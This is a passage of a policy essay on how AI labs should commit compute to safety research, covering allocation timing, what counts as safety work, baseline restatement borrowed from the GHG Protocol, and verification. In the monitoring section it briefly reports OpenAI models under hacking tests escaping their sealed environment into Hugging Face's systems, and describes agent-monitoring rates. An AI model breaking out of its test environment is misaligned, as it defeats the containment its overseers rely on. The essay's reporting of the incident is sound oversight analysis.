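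In Gan's baseline, giving safety more compute delays capabilities only slightly. When customers can't use the extra chips, the best constant division cuts capability research from 50 to 41 percent of compute, raises safety to 14 percent, and delays no capability by more than 1.2 months. Labs often worry that slowing down will let a rival overtake them, and the model doesn't include rivals who react, so a real lab could lose more than this.

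#### Why early spending helps

Gan compares several plans that take the same total service from customers. The full-speed plan leaves a 75 percent chance of losing control:

| Safety's share of all compute | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| More than a third at first, then lowered in steps to 5% | 51.0% |

The early plans do better because knowledge gained at the start makes everything that follows less dangerous. Customers also lose less by giving up compute early, when the lab has fewer chips and its models are less useful. In the version that starts at 25 percent, the best early plan lowers the chance to about 14 percent.

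Promises that start late fit this result poorly. In ptd's proposal, the 25 percent isn't due until just before AI outperforms top experts, which is the end of the period in Gan's model. By then the best plans have already cut safety back to 5 percent. A fixed amount starts early, but its share shrinks too fast. At Gan's rate of growth, an amount that starts at 14.8 percent would fall to less than 2 percent by the end of the 18 months.

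The case for cutting back later is weaker than the case for starting early. The baseline assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts, so late safety research can prevent little harm. It also assumes that the output of safety research depends on its share of compute, not the amount. If the amount matters too, as seems likely, growth makes late safety research more productive, and there is less reason to do the research early.

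Because of the same assumption, the model can't show whether a lab should promise an amount or a share, and citing its results as evidence for promising a share would be circular.

#### When a constant share costs little

Nobody knows how productive safety research will be. Gan tests whether this is a reason to wait before promising a number by making the regulator choose a constant split of compute before finding out how safety research works. The test's 13 scenarios vary in how productive safety research is, how well its lessons carry over to stronger models, whether it benefits from the lab's growing compute, and whether danger continues after the period ends.

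In the ten versions where safety research doesn't also improve capabilities, a lab that is going to promise a constant share gains little by waiting to learn more first. If it commits early, the chance of losing control is at most 0.15 percentage points higher than under the best constant division that a fully informed regulator could have chosen from the same options. A constant share still does worse than the early plans above, by 6 or 7 points.

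The result changes when safety research also makes models more capable. Capability research then slows down less than expected and customers lose less, so a regulator who knew this would have given safety more compute. A regulator who doesn't know it can choose a division of compute that is 5.9 points worse than the informed one, if customers can use all the chips that research frees up. Under some other assumptions the gap is 7 to 11 points. A drafter therefore has more to gain from finding out which safety projects also advance capabilities than from working out whether the right share is 15 or 20 percent.

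The starting point, with 5 percent of all compute going to safety and 50 percent to capability research, gives safety about 9 percent of research compute. Anthropic estimated its own share at about 6 percent for one week of 2026. The constant plan in the table needs about 23 percent.

### How much flexibility to leave

Labs have some good reasons to want flexibility. Safety needs can change suddenly. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and said that new safety monitoring would add about 20 percent to its compute use, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). A lab that had planned its compute a year earlier would have had trouble foreseeing this.

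But a promised minimum doesn't stop a lab from giving safety more. When a lab suddenly needs chips, it may take them from long-term safety research, and a minimum for that research prevents this. So OpenAI's case is a better argument for keeping spare compute than for a looser promise.

A stronger argument against a strict ratchet is that it would rule out the plans that do best in Gan's model. In the two-stage plan, the lab cuts safety's share of compute from 25.8 to 5 percent about a year into the period, when its total compute has quadrupled. If the lab began with 100 units of compute, safety's allocation would grow from about 26 units to about 103 and then drop to 20, which a ratchet would forbid.

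However, giving up the ratchet to allow this drop would be a mistake. The drop makes sense only if the lab knows how far through the dangerous period it is and the danger is about to end. A lab under pressure from customers and rivals has a strong incentive to convince itself of both, so it should need outside agreement before making such a cut.

Smaller changes in timing are less worrying. A safety team may need two months to prepare a large experiment and then four times its usual compute to run it. The commitment can allow for this by letting the lab fall short in one quarter and make up the difference over the next two.

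When a lab gives safety less than it committed, the shortfall should carry over to the next year in percentage points, so that growth does not shrink it. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute this year and owes safety 20 percent of them, but gives it nothing, and has 300 units next year. If the shortfall carries over as 20 units, the lab can make it up with less than 7 percent of next year's compute, so it gains by delaying. If the shortfall carries over as 20 percentage points, the lab has to give safety an extra 60 units, and it gains nothing by delaying.

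The opposite applies when a lab gives more than it owes and wants credit for the excess. If an extra 10 percentage points this year let the lab give 10 points less next year, it would hand over 10 units now and keep 30 later. Counting the credit in units of compute prevents this. That rewards early giving less than Gan's results suggest it should, but a lab that wants to spend more on safety early can promise a higher share for the first year or two.

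For most labs, the best basic commitment is a share of the current quarter's research compute that rises in small steps as models improve, with a capped ratchet. If a lab will accept only one of these parts, it should be the share, because the ratchet matters only in a downturn and the steps are easy to add later. A fixed amount, by contrast, loses most of its value in the first year.

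## Defining which work counts as safety

A lab that has promised a share of its research compute to safety can reach that share without reassigning any chips, by counting more of its existing work as safety. Dean and Larsen's imaginary lab has 70 research chips, so a 20 percent promise commits 14 of them to safety. Only 4 chips are used for research with minimal effect on capabilities, and another 4 run misuse classifiers. Suppose that 3 of the chips in capability research monitor the lab's own AI agents and another 3 train its products to behave better.

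| What the lab counts as safety | Chips | Share of the 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4 | 5.7% |
| The above plus misuse classifiers | 8 | 11.4% |
| The above plus monitoring of its own agents | 11 | 15.7% |
| The above plus training for better-behaved products | 14 | 20% |

The lab has kept its promise on paper, but its safety researchers still have 4 chips. It has also counted compute from outside the total of 70, because the classifiers are part of serving customers.

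### The climate counterpart: renewable energy certificates

Companies with climate pledges can improve their figures in a similar way. In many countries, a wind or solar plant receives a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates and can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. A company that buys enough certificates can report that its electricity caused no emissions, although it still draws the same power from the same grid.

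Suppose a factory uses 100,000 megawatt-hours a year from a grid that emits 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so its electricity causes 40,000 tons of emissions. If the factory buys 100,000 certificates from a wind farm that opened ten years ago, it can report zero emissions from electricity, but the wind farm generates no more than before.

Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues measured the effect of these certificates in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (2022), a study of 115 companies with targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative. The companies' combined reported emissions from purchased energy fell by about 31 percent between 2015 and 2019. Not counting the certificates, the fall was about 10 percent. If the trend continued, 42 percent of the cuts the companies had promised in these emissions would not reduce actual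 emissions. The estimate relies on earlier evidence that buying certificates rarely gets new clean power built. A long-term contract with a plant that still needs funding is more likely to add supply.

Misuse classifiers stop some real harm, but a lab would run most of them even without a commitment, so counting them raises the reported figure and adds little safety work. The test for each activity is whether the lab would do it anyway. Nobody can answer this exactly, but it is more likely if customers pay for the activity, a law requires it, the lab needs it to keep its own research under control, or it makes the models better.

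### The hard cases

Research that improves both safety and capability is the hardest to classify. For example, a model that finds mistakes in another model's code helps people supervise AI agents and also helps the lab train better coding models. Gan notes that a cloud provider can see whether a job trains a model or serves customers, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder.

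Giving mixed projects partial credit would require someone to estimate a fraction for every project, and the people who know a project best usually want it to count. Giving no credit is simpler, though it could push researchers away from valuable work that also makes models more capable. That risk seems acceptable because a lab already has a commercial reason to fund research that improves its models, so the commitment matters more for safety research that brings no such return.

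Training that makes products better behaved is a similar case. Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests, follow instructions and admit uncertainty, and few customers would pay for a model without this training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the lab trains the model to give answers they prefer, came partly out of safety research and became a standard way to make chatbots useful. A commitment can separate finding a method from applying it, so that experiments count if they study why such training fails or whether a model has only learned to look well behaved. The run that trains the next product shouldn't count, because the lab needs that run to have something to sell.

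Misuse classifiers scan customers' requests and the model's answers, so the compute they need grows with the number of customers. If a lab counts this compute as safety work, its safety total rises whenever its sales do. The lab can count the compute it uses to design and test a new classifier, but not the compute it uses to run one on customer traffic.

#### Monitoring AI agents

Monitoring causes the same problem inside the lab. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills got out of their sealed-off test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the critical level for cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. The company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

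Constantin reports that OpenAI also introduced new monitoring for its riskiest work, which adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers. That figure is not a research share, because the monitoring is a safeguard and OpenAI measures its cost only against the work it monitors.

A lab could still be tempted to count this monitoring as safety work. If monitoring all of a lab's capability research took this much compute, it would use 20 chips for every 100 chips of research, or a sixth of the total. The lab could then meet a promise to devote 15 percent of its compute to safety without running any safety experiments. Its reported safety work would also grow as it gave more capability research to AI agents.

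According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026 and found that its real-time monitoring system had blocked about 0.002 percent of them. Another system reviews agents' finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. The 50 or so most urgent go to human reviewers.

A monitor that catches the same bad actions with half the compute is an improvement, but a lab that counts monitoring toward its safety compute commitment would get less credit after switching to it. For monitoring, it makes more sense to promise coverage, for example that the lab will check every action by agents that can change its training code.

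#### Security and legal requirements

Security protects the public from stolen or escaped models, and it also protects the lab's most valuable property. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the August post about the pause, groups securing research environments, monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work, and alignment research under one heading on stronger safeguards. That grouping is fine in a blog post, but in a commitment it would let a lab use resources promised for research on security instead. The risk is greater for promises of money and staff than for promises of compute, because security mostly needs engineers and equipment.

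Laws can turn voluntary work into required work. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, so a lab can no longer skip a test that its framework describes. Suppose a lab has promised 15 percent of its research compute to safety, and a new law then requires tests that use 5 percent. If those tests count toward the promise, the lab's voluntary contribution falls to 10 percent.

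Safety tests are still safety work when someone else requires them, and the lab should publish what they cost. It can also count testing that clearly exceeds the legal minimum. But a test that only measures how well a model writes code shouldn't count at all, because the lab needs that result to develop the model.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety research had used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, a figure that leaves out several of these categories. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). One use it suggested for such figures was reserving resources for safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research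 Compute in July*.

Anthropic's count of safety research excluded work that improved both safety and capability. It also excluded the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers, so Anthropic calls the estimate conservative. IT之家 and EconoTimes report the result but not the test Anthropic used to classify each project.

How a lab counts mixed work could make a large difference. If 15 percent of Anthropic's other research compute served both purposes, a looser definition would have produced a figure of 20 percent for the same week. Anthropic has not said how much mixed work there was, so outsiders cannot tell whether the looser figure would have been 7 percent or 30 percent.

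One week is also a short period to judge by. Suppose a large training run takes over chips that had been serving customers and doubles the compute used for non-safety research. Safety's share of research compute would fall from 6 to about 3 percent, even though safety researchers had as many chips as before. A lab that could choose which week to measure could avoid one with such a run.

Anthropic says that comparisons between labs still need common methods and independent checks. Such figures are easy to misreport. Anthropic also published a figure of about 12 percent, which IT之家 describes as safety's share of the compute used in AI-driven research. EconoTimes describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, which doesn't measure safety work. EconoTimes is more likely to be right, because Anthropic also discussed limiting the compute available to AI research agents, and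 that would require measuring how much they use. Readers who relied on IT之家's description could conclude that safety gets twice its usual share when AI does the research.

### Two written definitions

Two proposals from November 2026 try to define the boundary between safety and capability work in writing. Both support plans to slow AI development, so they define capability work, and safety work is part of whatever falls outside that definition.

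Dean and Larsen count compute as capability work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering data, training stronger models, and running the lab's own models to support any of these. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs. The last column below shows how the resulting categories would fit a promise of safety research.

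| Category | What it covers | Toward a safety research promise |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Answering outside users, including answers that later feed into training | Does not count |
| Safeguard classifiers | Monitors that check for misuse | Does not count; report separately |
| Internal use of models for safety | Evaluations and other runs without significant benefit to capabilities | Counts if it is research that no law requires |
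| Non-capabilities research | Research with minimal benefit to capabilities | Counts if its purpose is safety |
| Capabilities research | All other research and development | Does not count |

The wording doesn't settle how to classify a project with a small benefit for capabilities. Capability compute is compute with "any" positive effect on capabilities, but non-capabilities research has "minimal" effects, and internal use counts as safety if it has no "significant" ones. Dean and Larsen think the exact definition matters little as long as labs can't use the non-capabilities category for work that advances capabilities a lot. That may be right for a slowdown, but the exact wording matters more for a safety promise, because small disputed projects can add up to most of what a lab counts as safety.

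*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for a definition. Limiting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially. The limit should still do so when companies reshape or rename their projects to escape it. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how useful it is for capabilities.

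Westover and Sheffield point out that a definition that treats everything a lab does as capability work would meet all three. They prefer a narrower one so that labs can use their remaining compute for safety, and so that outside access to models can spread power and information about what the models can do. Their definition therefore doesn't count "narrow safety activities" or "narrow product development" as capability work. When in doubt, they would rather label harmless work as capability work than miss real capability work. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible.

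Their rule for doubtful cases suits a safety promise well. If the lab can't show that a project belongs in the safety figure, it leaves the project out and still counts the project's chips in the total, as capability research. This gives the lab a reason to design projects with a clear purpose.

Other parts of these proposals are harder to apply to safety promises. Work that doesn't advance capabilities isn't necessarily safety work. A lab could give thousands of chips to narrow product development without advancing capabilities or making anything safer, so a safety promise needs its own definition of safety work. Westover and Sheffield also suggest that if their definition proves too hard to apply, narrow safety work could go back into the capability category. A slowdown could still work after that change, but a safety promise would have nothing left to count. Ignoring activities that use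 little compute makes sense only for compute promises. Theoretical research may need very few chips but several of a lab's best people, so a staff promise has to cover it.

### Rules for the draft

The commitment should begin with a positive description, such as research whose main purpose is to find, understand or prevent harmful behaviour in AI models, and which is not expected to make models more capable. The following rules make that description harder to stretch:

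- Report research, safeguards and compliance on separate lines. Only research counts toward the promised share. Safeguards include classifiers, agent monitoring and security, and compliance covers whatever the law requires. The imaginary lab would report 4 chips of research and 7 of safeguards, and readers would see that it still owes research 10 chips.
- List the exclusions by name. Besides the hard cases above, the list should include production training, tests of ordinary capabilities, and chips that the lab has reserved for safety but not used.
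- Count nothing that isn't also in the total. This rule alone would have kept the misuse classifiers out of the imaginary lab's figure.
- Treat doubtful and mixed projects as capability research. The lab can publish a separate figure for mixed work, so that it gets public recognition without credit toward the promise.
- Freeze the definition for the whole term of the commitment. New kinds of safety work will appear, and the lab can report them on a line of their own until the next term. Otherwise the lab can add a category in any year when it is about to fall short.
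- Publish a sample of the projects that the lab counted.

The sample is useful because readers can judge a description of a project much more easily than a percentage. Dean and Larsen suggest describing about 30 non-capabilities projects in each disclosure, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. A project that uses ten times as many chips is then ten times as likely to appear. If a fraction p of the counted compute doesn't belong there, the chance that a sample of 30 includes at least one wrong project is roughly:

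chance = 1 − (1 − p)^30

The chance of catching wrongly counted work is 45 percent when 2 percent of the compute is wrongly counted, 79 percent when 5 percent is, and 96 percent when 10 percent is. These figures assume that readers recognise every wrongly counted project from its description. If they recognise only half, the chance in the 5 percent case drops from 79 to 53 percent. Each description should therefore give the project's purpose, its compute, and whether its code or data went into a model that the lab sells or uses for research. An outside auditor can check the descriptions against the lab's logs.

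Dean and Larsen warn that labs can misclassify capability work without anyone meaning to deceive, because people respond to the measure. A research manager whose project could plausibly count as either safety or capability work will tend to describe it in whichever way gets it more chips. The people who classify projects shouldn't work for the teams that gain from the result, and the lab should state explicitly that it has not counted capability work as safety.

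A strict definition makes any given percentage harder to reach. Anthropic would have to more than triple its 6 percent to meet a 20 percent promise under its own definition, and a lab that counts strictly will look worse than a rival that counts everything. A drafter may have to accept a lower percentage to get a better definition, but this is usually worthwhile. In the imaginary lab, a strict promise of 10 percent would give safety research 7 chips, while the loose promise of 20 percent left it with 4.

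## Setting the baseline and the events that reopen it

A lab's safety share can change even if its definition of safety work stays fixed and no chips move between teams. The lab might buy a company that does little safety research, or change how many old chips it counts as equal to one new chip. To tell such changes from a real cut, readers need a baseline that gives the lab's total, its counted safety work and the resulting share for a stated starting period.

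Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether safety's share of a lab's resources has risen or fallen since the lab made its commitment. The lab can still work out what it must provide under a share commitment, because that is the promised fraction of each quarter's total. Companies with climate pledges also need a baseline to measure change, and a lab can copy much of the GHG Protocol's approach.

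### How the GHG Protocol does it

WBCSD, a business association that runs the GHG Protocol with the World Resources Institute, published the current rules in 2004 as part of the Corporate Standard. A company that follows them takes five steps:

1. It chooses a base year for which it has verifiable data and explains the choice. It can also average several years to smooth out an unusual one.
2. It writes a recalculation policy, which sets out when it will restate the base-year figure.
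3. It sets a significance threshold, the size a change must reach before it restates, and discloses it.
4. It restates the base year after any merger, acquisition, divestment, outsourcing, change of method or error that passes the threshold, whether this raises or lowers the figure.
5. It leaves the base year alone when it grows or shrinks in the ordinary way, which includes opening and closing its own sites.

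The last two steps differ in whether total emissions have changed. A company that buys a factory takes over emissions that were already reaching the atmosphere, but building one adds new emissions.

In one of the standard's examples, a company emits 50 tons of carbon dioxide in its base year and 80 tons after buying a factory. The factory emitted 15 tons in the base year, so the company restates its base-year emissions as 65 tons, and the measured increase is 15 tons instead of 30. In another example, a company's emissions fall from 75 tons in the base year to 60 after it sells a business unit. The unit emitted 25 of the 75 tons, so the company restates its base-year emissions as 50 tons, and the measured change is an increase of 10 tons instead of a cut of 15.

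If the acquired factory opened after the base year, the company adds nothing to its base-year emissions and counts all of the factory's emissions as an increase.

### What the revision would change

Under the current GHG Protocol Corporate Standard, each company chooses the size of the threshold for reopening its baseline. Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *Key requirements of the GHG Protocol Corporate Standard* (2025) lists six mandatory rules for tracking emissions over time, and none of them gives a number.

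A working group is now revising the standard. In 2025 it voted on the rolling base year, which moves forward at regular intervals (GHG Protocol, *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 1, Meeting #11*, 2025). It also held polls in January 2026 (GHG Protocol, *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 1, Meeting #12*, 2026) and August 2026 (GHG Protocol, *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #8*, 2026). All of these polls are indicative, so the group could still change its mind.

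| Proposal | In favor | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the rolling base year | 41 of 47 | 2025 |
| Require a base year that represents typical conditions | 43 of 50 | January 2026 |
| Require a numerical threshold | 36 of 51 | January 2026 |
| Add all types of change together when applying the threshold | 35 of 51 | January 2026 |
| Recommend a threshold of at most 5 percent for each emissions scope | 24 of 35 | August 2026 |
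| Recommend that companies publish restated figures for recent years | 37 of 50 | January 2026 |
| Recommend that they also publish the original figures | 31 of 50 | January 2026 |

Members who wanted to drop the rolling base year said companies could use it to hide poor performance. One member who disagreed thought it might suit sectors that change rapidly. AI does change rapidly, but a rolling baseline would be a bad choice for a safety promise. If a lab's safety share shrank by a tenth every year, each report would show only a small decline from the year before, even though a share that started at 10 percent would be down to 5.9 percent after five years.

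In GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Subgroup 1, Meeting #14* (2026), 14 of 15 members backed the 5 percent threshold for scopes 1 and 2. For scope 3, which covers suppliers and customers, 10 of 16 chose 5 percent and 4 preferred 10 percent. The SBTi already requires a threshold of 5 percent or less for the targets it approves.

The new version will combine the GHG Protocol's separate standards for company emissions. The GHG Protocol expects to publish it jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and the two are working to harmonize their rules, including ISO 14064-1, ISO's standard for company emissions. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) estimates that a draft for public comment will appear in the second quarter of 2027 and the final standard in late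 2028. A lab that wants these rules before then should write them into its own commitment.

### Choosing a baseline period for a lab

A baseline period when safety's share was unusually low would make a lab's later record look better, just as a base year with unusually high emissions makes later cuts look larger. For example, if a large training run cut safety's share of compute from 6 to 3 percent for a few weeks, a lab that used those weeks as its baseline could later say it had doubled the share, even though the share had only returned to 6 percent when the run ended.

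A baseline of four consecutive quarters, ending just before the lab announces its promise, would make this much harder. The lab should publish figures for each quarter as well as the whole year, because growth gives the later quarters more weight. If its compute quadruples over a year at a steady rate, the last quarter contains about 39 percent of the year's total.

The GHG Protocol recommends using the earliest relevant year with reliable data as the base year, and European reporting rules allow a target's base year to be up to three years old. Both approaches suit companies that change slowly. A lab that quadruples its compute every year has 64 times as much after three years, so a baseline that old describes a very different company.

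### Which events should reopen the baseline

The table applies the GHG Protocol's approach to events at an AI lab.

| Event | Restate the baseline? |
|---|---|
| The lab opens a data center or rents more chips | No, this is ordinary growth |
| It buys another company | Yes, if that company existed in the baseline period |
| It sells or spins off part of its research | Yes |
| It moves work from its own chips to rented ones | No, if the total covers both |
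| It leases spare chips to another company | No, unless it hands over a whole research operation with them |
| It buys a new generation of chips | No |
| It changes how it converts between types of chip | Yes |
| It reorganises its teams | Only if it now counts different work as safety |
| It changes its definition of safety work | Yes |
| It finds an error in the baseline | Yes |

The rule about ordinary growth matters most because growth dilutes promises of fixed amounts. If a lab could restate its baseline whenever it opened a data center, it could explain away any fall in the share of resources that goes to safety.

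#### Spin-offs

Suppose a lab uses 100 units of research compute, 10 of them for safety, and sells a division that used 20 of those units, none for safety. Safety's share rises from 10 to 12.5 percent, although the safety researchers have no more compute than before. If the lab restates its baseline to 12.5 percent, the apparent gain disappears.

The lab could instead spin off half of its safety team, along with 5 units of compute, as a separate nonprofit. It would keep 5 safety units out of 95, or 5.3 percent. The restated baseline would also be 5.3 percent, so a chart of the restated figures would show no change. Restating the baseline therefore can't protect the safety team here, so the lab has to still owe the share it promised.

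#### Leased compute

GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* explains that whether a company counts leased equipment as its own depends on how it defines control. Under "operational control", a company that rents equipment and runs it normally counts the emissions as its own. Under "financial control", it counts emissions from equipment on an ordinary lease in scope 3, outside its own operations.

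Labs rent most of their chips, so a total based on financial control could leave out most of their research compute. If the total covers all the compute a lab uses, moving a project to rented chips doesn't change it. Chips that the lab leases to an outside company leave its research total until the lease ends, but they should stay in the total if the company is using them to do research for the lab.

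#### New chips and new conversion ratios

In emissions accounting, a company that switches to a cleaner fuel doesn't restate its base year, because its emissions really changed. A company that finds a better way to estimate its old emissions restates the base year if the difference is significant. Similarly, buying faster chips is a real change for a lab, while revising its estimate of how much faster they are is a change of method.

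In the earlier example of a lab with equal numbers of old and new chips, safety's 40,000 old chips made up 8 percent of the computing power because each new chip counted as 4 old ones. If the lab later decides that a new chip is worth only 3 old ones, safety's share rises to 10 percent without any change in its chips. The lab should also apply the new ratio to any of these chips in its baseline.

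However, the newest ratio isn't always right for an older period. Under the GHG Protocol, for example, emissions from electricity should reflect the power grid as it was in the year in question. Similarly, if better software makes the new chips faster in 2027, the lab shouldn't apply that gain to work it did in 2026.

#### Teams and definitions

If a lab counts safety work by activity, moving people between departments doesn't change the baseline. But the lab might move a team that trains its products to behave better into the safety department and start counting that team's 3 units of compute, which would raise safety's share of 100 units from 10 to 13 percent. If the team also used 3 units in the baseline period, the restated baseline is 13 percent too, and the lab has made no progress.

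A lab should freeze its definition for the whole term, in which case this question will arise only when it writes its next commitment. If it wants to adopt a stricter definition earlier, it can publish the figure under that definition separately while it finishes the term under the old definition. It then gets credit for honesty without reducing its commitment.

### A worked merger

Suppose a lab used 100 units of research compute in its baseline period, 10 of them for safety, and promised to give safety at least 10 percent from then on. It then buys a firm that used 25 units in the same period, 1 of them for safety. The restated baseline is:

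(10 + 1) / (100 + 25) = 11 / 125 = 8.8 percent

This record is accurate because the two companies together gave safety 8.8 percent before the merger. If the merged lab also gives it 8.8 percent, nobody has taken chips away from safety researchers. Without the restatement, readers would see a fall from 10 to 8.8 percent and might think safety researchers had lost chips.

But the lab must not treat 8.8 percent as its new promise. If it did, it would have to give safety only 11 of its 125 units instead of 12.5, and 44 instead of 50 once its research compute reached 500 units. If it did the same after buying three more firms of 25 units each that did no safety research, its baseline would fall to 11 units out of 200, or 5.5 percent, and it would have cut its promise almost in half without announcing it.

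Restating the baseline must therefore never lower the promised share. It can raise it, so after each restatement the lab should owe the larger of:

- the share it had already promised
- the restated baseline

The second part matters when a lab buys a firm that does a lot of safety research. If the acquired firm had used 5 of its 25 units for safety, the restated baseline would be 15 out of 125, or 12 percent. A promise still set at 10 percent would let the lab cut some of the safety work it had just bought. In *Base year recalculation*, a post on the SBTi's forum, Howard similarly advises financial institutions to check that their targets are still ambitious enough after they restate their base year.

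One objection is that the rule makes mergers a burden, because the lab has to bring the other firm's research up to its own standard. The burden is largest when the two are similar in size. If the lab merged with another that gave safety 2 of its 100 units, the two together would have 12 safety units and owe 20. But they could close the gap as they grew. If their research compute tripled to 600 units, they would owe 60, and could provide the missing 48 by giving safety 12 percent of the 400 new units. They would be short for a few quarters, so the commitment should set a deadline for catching up.

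#### Deals that don't look like acquisitions

A lab can hire most of a firm's researchers and license its models without buying the firm. It can also set up a joint venture that runs research on its behalf. The GHG Protocol's working group is considering a catch-all trigger for events that its list doesn't name. In August, 22 of 36 members fully supported this and another 8 supported it with minor edits. A lab's commitment needs a similar clause that covers any deal that transfers control of research, whatever its legal form.

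If the lab is bought, the promise should cover all AI research the buyer controls. Otherwise, the buyer could move the lab's projects into a division the promise doesn't cover.

#### Timing and missing records

When a company acquires another business mid-year, the GHG Protocol recommends restating the whole year but lets the company count only the months after the deal until it does a full restatement the following year. Minutes from GHG Protocol (2026) record an argument that restated figures for part of a year aren't worth the extra burden. In August, 23 of 31 members still fully supported keeping the option.

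A company may also postpone the restatement until the following year. That is too slow for a lab, whose compute could have quadrupled by then. Two quarters should be enough, and the lab should owe the full safety share of the combined total from the day the deal closes.

An acquired firm may have no record of how it used its compute. The working group prefers to estimate missing data, for instance by taking reliable figures from a recent year and scaling them back. Cloud bills would let a lab estimate the firm's total compute this way, but not how much went to safety. If the lab assumed that none did, it would lower its own baseline share and make its later figures look better. A safer rule is to assume that the firm gave safety the same share of compute as the lab did, which leaves the baseline share unchanged.

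### Small changes that add up

A 5 percent threshold works only if the lab measures the change against the right total. A white paper from WBCSD describes a company whose method updates change its scope 3 emissions by 5 percent, but change all the emissions its target covers by only 4 percent. Under the paper's rules, the company doesn't have to restate anything.

This approach would be far too loose for a lab. Suppose a lab counts 10 of its 100 units of research compute as safety work, then starts counting another 4 units of existing work. The change is 4 percent of the total, which is under the threshold, but it raises the safety figure by 40 percent. The lab should therefore apply the threshold separately to its total and to its counted safety work, much as the working group wants companies to apply it to each emissions scope.

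Several changes can also each stay under the threshold but together exceed it. Suppose a lab inflates its safety figure by 4 percent every quarter by relabelling projects and choosing convenient chip conversions, and gives safety researchers only what it needs to keep reporting 10 percent. After five years, safety's share would be 4.6 percent by the original method.

The solution is to add up all changes since the last restatement. In this example, the lab would pass 5 percent in the second quarter. The Corporate Standard warns that minor changes can become significant together, and WBCSD cites a California registry that used a threshold of 10 percent, counted cumulatively from the base year. The white paper also adds different types of change together. One of its companies has a structural change of 3 percent, errors of 5 percent and a method change of 2 percent, so it has to restate.

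A lab shouldn't let changes in opposite directions cancel out when it decides whether to restate its baseline. If correcting an error lowers its safety figure by 4 percent and relabelling a project raises it by 4 percent, the published figure stays the same even though the lab now counts less suitable work. Adding the sizes of the two changes gives 8 percent, which requires a restatement. The working group hadn't considered this question until a member raised it in August. That member favored letting changes cancel out for most mergers and sales.

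Another member pointed out that an error below the threshold could still change whether a lab appears to have met its target. If a lab promises 10 percent and reports 10.1 percent when the correct figure is 9.9, the error is only about 2 percent of the safety figure, but the lab has missed its target. Any error that changes whether a lab appears to have met its target should trigger a correction, however small the error is.

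These rules would lead to more restatements, and one member warned that restating adds to the cost of assurance. The added cost is probably lower for a lab that logs every computing job than for a manufacturer trying to reconstruct a factory's old fuel use.

### Publishing the old and new figures together

The working group was less united on publishing the original figures, with 15 of 50 members opposed. Some thought two sets of numbers would confuse readers, or that anyone interested could look up the old reports.

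Readers need the restated figures, as an example from the GHG Protocol shows. A company reported 1,000 tons of emissions in its base year and now emits 636. It has since sold a subsidiary and adopted a method that gives lower results, so its base year is restated as 750 tons. The real cut is about 15 percent, rather than the 36 percent calculated from the original figure.

The original figures matter just as much for a safety promise. Suppose that a year after the merger described above, the lab has 250 units of research compute and gives 22 of them to safety.

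| Figures | Baseline period | A year after the merger |
|---|---|---|
| As first published | 10 of 100 (10%) | 22 of 250 (8.8%) |
| Restated to include the acquired firm | 11 of 125 (8.8%) | 22 of 250 (8.8%) |
| Owed under the promise | 10 of 100 (10%) | 25 of 250 (10%) |

If the lab published only the restated row, it would seem to have held safety's share steady, while the original row alone would make it seem to have cut that share by 1.2 percentage points. With all three rows, readers can see that the fall came partly from buying a firm with a lower share, and that the lab still has to give safety 3 more units.

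In every report, a lab should compare restated figures with the original ones, because readers may not be able to find the originals if the lab has edited or removed its web pages. The GHG Protocol's newest standard, on land use and carbon removal, requires companies to make this comparison. The lab should also list each change since the baseline period with its date, cause and size, including changes too small to trigger a restatement.

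## Reporting the figures and having outsiders check them

Even if a lab publishes every figure its commitment requires, both original and restated, some of them may be wrong. So far, almost everything known about how labs divide their resources comes from the labs themselves, from anonymous sources or from outside estimates.

### What outsiders can work out alone

Anyone can count how much of a lab's published research is about safety. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. A Gemini model sorted them by title alone into safety, capabilities and other work. The share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and clearly fell at Anthropic. Finke acknowledges that Anthropic's product teams may have started to publish more, but concludes that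 its reputation for safety mostly dates from around 2023.

One reader of the cross-posted version pointed out that Finke's count had missed a separate website where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts. Another objected that labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so published work can't show how much of their frontier research is about safety. Finke asked whether better public data would help, and the commenter replied that answering the question would require data from inside the labs.

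The second objection is more serious. Suppose a lab has 100 research projects, 10 of them on safety, and publishes 5 of the safety projects and 5 of the other 90. Safety makes up half of its publications but only a tenth of its projects. If the lab then becomes more secretive and stops publishing its non-safety work, safety rises to 100 percent of its publications even though no researchers have moved to safety work.

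### How a compute allocation disclosure would work

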